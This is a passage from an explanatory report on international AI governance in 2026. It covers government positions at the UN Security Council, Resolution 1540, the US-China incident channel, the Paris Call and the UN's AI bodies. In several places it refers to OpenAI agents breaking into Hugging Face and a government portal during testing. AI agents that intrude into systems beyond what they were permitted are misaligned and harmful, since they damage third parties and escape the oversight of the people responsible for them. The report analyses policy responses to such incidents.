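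Much of what AI companies have said and done about slowing down probably falls outside the ban. A company may slow its own work, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, and rivals may lobby a government together. Several companies may also do the same thing at the same time if they haven't agreed to. The four laboratories' public endorsements of a slower pace are harder to classify. No endorsement gave a rate or a date, and an agreement with no terms is difficult to enforce. A private understanding about release dates would be far more serious.

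Amodei wants government support for cooperation between companies. If a government sets the pace or approves the agreement, officials can weigh the harm to customers against the danger to the public, instead of leaving that judgment to companies that may profit from the restriction.

Slowing AI development could spread power or preserve the existing lead. Anthropic's wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so companies further behind get a little more time to catch up. A rule that slowed every developer equally would leave them in the same order, and a cap on total computing power would favour those who already had the most chips.

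### Where each measure would move power

The table gives the likely effect of each measure. It includes two that neither Altman nor Amodei proposed to the Council: the power to block a model, which comes from Amodei's essays, and Delangue's open models.

| Measure | Who would gain knowledge or power | Effect on the leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards for tests | Governments, and customers if they can see the results | Their lead stays; it could grow if they write the standards |
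| Incident reports | Authorities, and the public if they publish the reports | Less secrecy, same lead |
| Notifications between governments | Governments that take part | Almost none |
| Secure channels for threats | Whoever gets access to them | Little, but outsiders inside the channels could defend themselves better |
| Evidence of control before training | The companies or an authority, depending on who judges | Could slow the leaders first |
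| A ban on AI bioweapons, with verification | Governments and inspectors | Little for closed models; could restrict open ones |
| Power to block a model | The government that holds it | They lose the final say over release |
| Open models | Anyone with enough computing power | Their lead shrinks, and misuse becomes easier |

Common tests would show how far ahead the leaders are without helping anybody catch up. Still, a country choosing an AI supplier could compare models on evidence other than the sellers' claims, and a small company with a safer model could prove it. Both benefits depend on publishing the results, which neither man clearly asked for.

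The companies often know about their failures long before anyone else, and incident reports would take away that advantage. Delangue, whose company was a victim, called for full traces when he spoke to the Council, which would go further. For the secure channels, the most important question is who could join. If only large companies and rich governments could, the channels would protect those who are already best defended. Hugging Face had a few hundred employees when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and a rule that admitted only operators of power grids and banks would have left it out.

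The stronger forms of oversight would move power from companies to governments. In a democracy, this is an improvement in one respect, because voters can remove a government but not the head of OpenAI. Even a company's own board may find it hard to remove its chief executive. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, but Amodei says the industry should look for structures that go further.

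Governments can abuse AI too, and on a larger scale than companies, since they have police and armies. The June essay therefore proposes limits on the state. Amodei wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with a judge or legal panel able to switch them off. He would also ban the use of these weapons inside the United States and stop American agencies from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. Published accounts of his speech to the Council mention none of these limits, although they would be relevant to several of its members.

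One of his proposals would give ordinary people direct access to strong AI. Anyone facing a government penalty or lawsuit would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the AI the government used against them. A small business accused of breaking tax law, for example, could examine the evidence as thoroughly as the tax office had. The right would be hardest to enforce against intelligence agencies, which are unlikely to tell a suspect which model they used.

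## How did governments respond, and what has been agreed since?

At the Council meeting, Britain and France supported common international rules for frontier AI, while the United States rejected any new global structure. China wanted the UN to lead, and Russia wanted each country to set its own controls. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for incidents. Six countries and ten companies had also signed a voluntary declaration in Paris. Neither step is known to be legally binding.

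### The American case against global rules

On 22 September, the day before the Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted no "globalist scheme" for AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He intended to encourage the technology rather than restrict it, but said his government would watch it closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly.

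Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about controlling AI did not justify a pause or new global governance. He urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to cooperate by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

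There are good arguments for this position. Voters can remove a national government but not an international regulator, and a world body would give a say over AI to governments that use it to spy on their own citizens. Treaty talks may also be too slow for tests that go out of date in months, and Britain built one of the best government testing institutes without a treaty. Kratsios also said that the United States wanted its allies to share in the benefits of AI, and a worldwide slowdown would delay those benefits for everyone.

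But neither national expertise nor shared best practices would have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner that an agent had got into a government portal. A country can regulate foreign companies that sell to its people, but it has little power over tests they run in their own countries.

Kratsios objected mainly to international bodies with authority over American companies, so his position is compatible with some of what Altman and Amodei requested. Common ways of measuring a model are close to shared best practices, and one government can warn another without a new institution.

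### China and Russia

Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He wanted countries to give equal weight to development and security. He warned against "digital hegemony", called for more open-source cooperation, and said technology companies should submit to public oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

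Fu returned to the subject in the Council on 24 November. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology. He also objected to technological barriers and to defining national security too broadly, probably with American limits on chip exports in mind.

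A country that cannot buy the best chips has reason to suspect that safety rules written by its rivals will preserve their lead. At the UN, China can help write the rules, and so can poorer countries that AI companies would not consult. China can also say that it regulates its own companies. Reuters notes that China has rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, whereas Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation.

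However, labels do little to prevent loss of control. Published accounts of Fu's two speeches also don't mention any willingness to let foreigners examine Chinese models, which Amodei's verification proposals would probably require. Fu's request for emergency response mechanisms is closer to what the two executives wanted, since a government can hardly respond to an emergency abroad without being told what happened.

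Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI begins with human control over what it does, but that each state should set its own controls. He wanted international talks to be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus, Shang and Tan reported. Consensus protects countries from rules that a few advanced states write for them. It also lets any government block a rule, and talks between governments alone would exclude the companies, which have most of the evidence.

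Russia and the United States therefore both prefer national controls, but only American controls could reach most of the leading developers. Russia has no comparable companies, so its controls would mainly govern how people in Russia use AI, and Russians would still depend on other governments to prevent an accident in a foreign laboratory.

### Britain and France

British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that the companies were right that preventing a disaster could not be left to them. He wanted a single set of global standards, more transparency from AI companies and better preparation for accidents. He said people would get the great benefits of AI only with proper regulation in place, whereas Kratsios treated safety rules as an obstacle to those benefits.

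This makes some sense, because hospitals and banks will be slow to adopt agents that might break into other people's systems. But Britain was asking for global standards before it had finished its own rules. At the end of November its government was still planning new legislation, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said companies should not develop AI capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He compared the present to the start of the atomic age, when, he said, governments also had to regulate a technology to get the most from it and avoid the worst.

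The comparison with nuclear control is apt but not very encouraging. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. The United States then proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work, with inspections, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. They never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency was not founded until 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970.

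A month after the meeting, Barrot called it the first stage of an international effort that would take time but was irreversible. President Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly in September that a race to build frontier models was under way and that France intended to take part. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and the ability to audit the systems it uses. More independent auditors would help with common tests, but a slowdown could be harder to arrange if more countries are competing.

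### What did the elected members want?

Liberia, one of the ten elected members in 2026, argued that the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a collective defence. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and stability was the Council's business. He warned against both too much regulation and too little, especially where AI is connected to cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

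Liberia has no frontier developer to regulate, yet an agent or a pathogen from abroad could harm its people. It would have little influence in talks between Washington and Beijing, but it has a vote in the Council. This is a good argument for bringing AI to the Council, even if the permanent members decide most of what happens there.

On 31 December 2025, two other elected members, Denmark and Greece, had joined France and Slovenia, which was about to leave the Council, in a statement on AI and international security. The statement recognised what AI could do for peace and the significant risks of using it irresponsibly, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

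### What the Council could do in law

The September meeting seems to have produced no agreed text. No resolution or joint statement appears in published accounts, and a briefing does not require either.

The easiest formal step would be a presidential statement, which the Council's president reads out on behalf of all 15 members. It would not legally bind companies or countries, but any member could block it by objecting to the wording. A few members can publish their own statement, as the four did in December 2025, but only on their own behalf.

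The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. To use them, it first decides under Article 39 that there is a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures that do not involve force under Article 41, such as trade bans or asset freezes, or authorise force under Article 42. Under Article 25, all UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, including those that had no vote.

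The Council can find a threat to peace even when no army is involved, as it did in 2014 with the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The July break-in at Hugging Face would be a weak case for such a finding, since it did limited damage and no state was behind it. A credible danger that terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen would be a much stronger one. The Council has not settled which AI dangers qualify. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes the implications of AI for Article 39 as underdeveloped.

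A Chapter VII resolution on AI would generally work through governments. For example, the Council could require every state to make developers report certain incidents, and each state would then need a law or order that applied to its own companies. That resembles Altman's plan, except that countries would have to pass the law.

### Resolution 1540 as a model

The Council has previously required countries to pass laws. In early 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted passing on nuclear technology, which his network had sold to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The main weapons treaties dealt mostly with governments' actions, and private smugglers could exploit countries with weak laws. The Council imposed the requirement on 28 April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII.

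The resolution has three main requirements:

- States must not help non-state actors, such as terrorists and smugglers, to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use these weapons.
- They must control the materials, for instance by keeping accounts of them, guarding them and checking exports.

States report to a committee of the Council, which can arrange help for those that need it. The resolution sets no standard penalties and lets each country decide the details of its laws. Nearly every country has reported at least once, but national laws vary a lot, and some countries had few trained officials to enforce new controls. Several governments complained in 2004 that the Council's 15 members were legislating for the rest of the world.

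Resolution 1540 already covers part of what worries Amodei. A terrorist group that makes a biological weapon breaks laws that the resolution requires countries to have, whether or not the group used AI. The resolution's controls on materials also cover technology on a country's own control list, if it could be used to make such weapons. A government could put a dangerous AI model on that list and restrict its export, but it would have to do so before anyone published the model.

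A new resolution of this kind could require states to make developers test whether frontier models can help with biological weapons. It would apply everywhere at once, while a treaty would take years to ratify. But most countries have no frontier developer, so the requirement would have little effect outside a few places, and the two most important, the United States and China, can veto the resolution.

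All five permanent members could vote for Resolution 1540 partly because it targeted terrorists and smugglers and did not restrict their own nuclear arsenals. A resolution against AI-assisted bioterrorism would appeal to them for the same reason. They would find it harder to accept rules against loss of control of AI, because those rules would restrict their own companies and perhaps their military laboratories.

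### What the veto makes unlikely

A Security Council resolution setting binding standards for frontier models would need nine of 15 votes and no veto. Even if France, Britain and all ten elected members gave it 12 votes, a single vote against from the United States, China or Russia would defeat it. An American veto would be likely after Trump's speech and Kratsios's statement, and Russia's insistence on national controls suggests that it might object too.

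Permanent members can abstain without blocking a resolution, and vetoing one can be politically damaging. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate each veto within ten working days, so a government that blocked a resolution against AI bioweapons would have to defend its veto before every other country. Trump would find this especially awkward, since he promised in 2025 to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with AI. A narrow resolution on biological weapons therefore has a better chance of adoption than one setting general standards, though none had emerged by early December.

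Procedural decisions, such as holding another meeting, need nine votes and cannot be vetoed. The Center on International Cooperation recommends that the Council make full use of what it already has, for example through regular briefings on AI and more work by its expert groups. It sees no agreement among the permanent members on a new body for AI.

The centre also argues that repeated debates can help to form customary international law, which grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Speeches about human control may therefore matter even without a vote. But custom forms slowly, and a state that objects clearly and consistently while it is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. The American statements of September could be evidence of such an objection.

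### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made faster progress with each other than in the Council. On 24 September, the day after the briefing, Trump hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control and called for more communication, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Altman was among the technology executives at the dinner that followed.

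After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is the closest thing so far to the notification system Amodei had requested a day before the summit. His request probably didn't prompt it, since the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had described a possible mechanism before the Council met.

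Such a channel could be useful if, say, an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank and Chinese officials suspected the US government. Washington could prevent retaliation by quickly explaining that a commercial test had gone wrong and how to stop the agent. But it would first have to hear about the break-in from the company, and in July OpenAI took 11 days to recognise its own agents.

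China would also have to believe the message, because a government that had ordered the attack could claim it was an accident. Records of what the agent did would make the claim more credible, but they might reveal how the company builds its models. The two governments would need to agree in advance how much evidence to share.

A warning also helps only if the other government answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Earlier US-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint agreement. The new arrangement benefits from the support of both presidents, but published accounts do not say which incidents it covers or how quickly warnings must be sent.

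Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

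A written text matters because "involved" could mean that an officer approves every target or only that somebody switches the system on. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. The 2026 promise would cover many more decisions if both sides confirmed it, but so far it is known only from Bessent's description.

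### The Paris Call

On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

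These promises cover the same subjects as two of the September requests, common testing and faster warnings, but they are limited. The Call sets no deadline for alerts and no common risk limits, and "where appropriate" may let a company decide when an outside test is necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with outside testers, so the alerts are probably the more important promise for them, given how late others learned of the summer's incidents.

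The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. In May 2024, Google and Meta had joined 14 other companies, including China's Z.ai under its former name, Zhipu AI, in making voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Those commitments were stricter on paper than the Paris Call and involved more of the industry.

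In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. It mostly expressed concern and asked little of anyone, which made it easier to sign. Still, a declaration signed by only six countries is a poor basis for a global standard. It would be more useful if its signers published a definition of a serious incident and started an alert system that others could join later.

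### Guterres's deadline and the UN's AI bodies

On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had proposed a similar framework to the General Assembly in September, so the main change was the deadline.

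The next day he told the Council that cooperation should include common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and safeguards to match those risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This is close to what Altman and Amodei asked for. He added that the companies must be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are, which is closer to Bengio's position.

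Guterres can propose a framework but cannot make governments accept it. His second term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. The General Assembly could adopt a framework without risk of a veto, but only as a recommendation. It would bind countries only if they turned it into a treaty and joined it.

The General Assembly can agree on modest texts. In March 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, also without a vote. The American position has hardened since then.

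Guterres wants countries to use two bodies that the Assembly set up in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess research on the risks and benefits of AI, but the panel can only give advice. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States was one of the two countries that voted against.

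The panel gives countries without their own testing institutes access to the same evidence as richer countries. Its September brief on the OpenAI agents shows that it can respond to recent events. But it has no power to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, so it depends on what companies publish and what outside researchers find.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting where all UN members can discuss rules for AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The second session would fall within Guterres's one-year deadline. The Dialogue cannot pass binding rules, but it gives countries outside the Security Council and the G20 a place to object to standards that others have written.

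Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not in the driver's seat of AI discussions but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". The autumn's events support his view, since the US-Chinese channel and the Paris Call came from outside the UN, but governments had to state their positions in public at the Council meeting.

### Britain's plan for the G20

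British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the centre of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 brings together 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. He told the General Assembly he wanted members to agree on global principles and standards that would provide transparency and access, improve preparedness and make AI development safe, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026).

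NTB's *Burnham* reports that Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its alliance with the United States, its ties with the EU and its cooperation with China, India and Brazil. On 30 November he proposed a Manchester Compact, which would call for incident reports, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems. These measures overlap heavily with Altman and Amodei's September requests.

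The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, none of which has a legal veto. But it normally works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. Its members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 despite an American boycott, so Britain could in theory go ahead without the United States. That would achieve little on AI, because the leading developers are American. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) concludes that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China to take part.

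On 21 September, Norway and Finland also launched an appeal for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Countries like these could adopt common definitions and contact points without waiting for the great powers. They also buy a lot of AI, so if their governments all required the same tests before buying a model, companies would have a commercial reason to comply, even in the United States.

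### Where each request stood in early December 2026

| Request | What exists | Whom it binds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards for tests (both men) | A shared guide from the network of government testers; outside tests under the Paris Call; Britain's plan for the G20 | The guide and the Call bind nobody in law; EU law requires tests from developers it covers | China's participation; shared methods for testing agents; agreed risk thresholds |
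| Incident reports and classification (Altman) | Reporting laws in the EU and California, with New York and Illinois to follow in January 2027; alerts under the Paris Call | Developers covered by those laws; the Call is voluntary | One definition that covers cases like the July break-in; a common deadline |
| Notifications between governments (Amodei) | The US-Chinese incident channel announced in September | The United States and China, by political promise | Published terms; a way to warn other countries |
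| Secure channels for flaws and threats (Altman) | Existing arrangements for reporting software flaws; no dedicated international channel announced since September | Nobody beyond existing national rules and contracts | Members, an operator and rules for admitting smaller organisations |
| Strong evidence of control before training (Altman) | Companies' own promises and safety frameworks | No developer, as an international duty | An independent judge and a standard of proof |
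| A ban on AI bioweapons (Amodei) | No new agreement; the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 already cover the weapons | Members of the convention; all UN members under the resolution | Duties that apply to AI models; inspections |
| Systems to verify commitments (Amodei) | Pilot projects and research; calls from Guterres for common methods | Nobody | A commitment for countries to verify, and access for inspectors |
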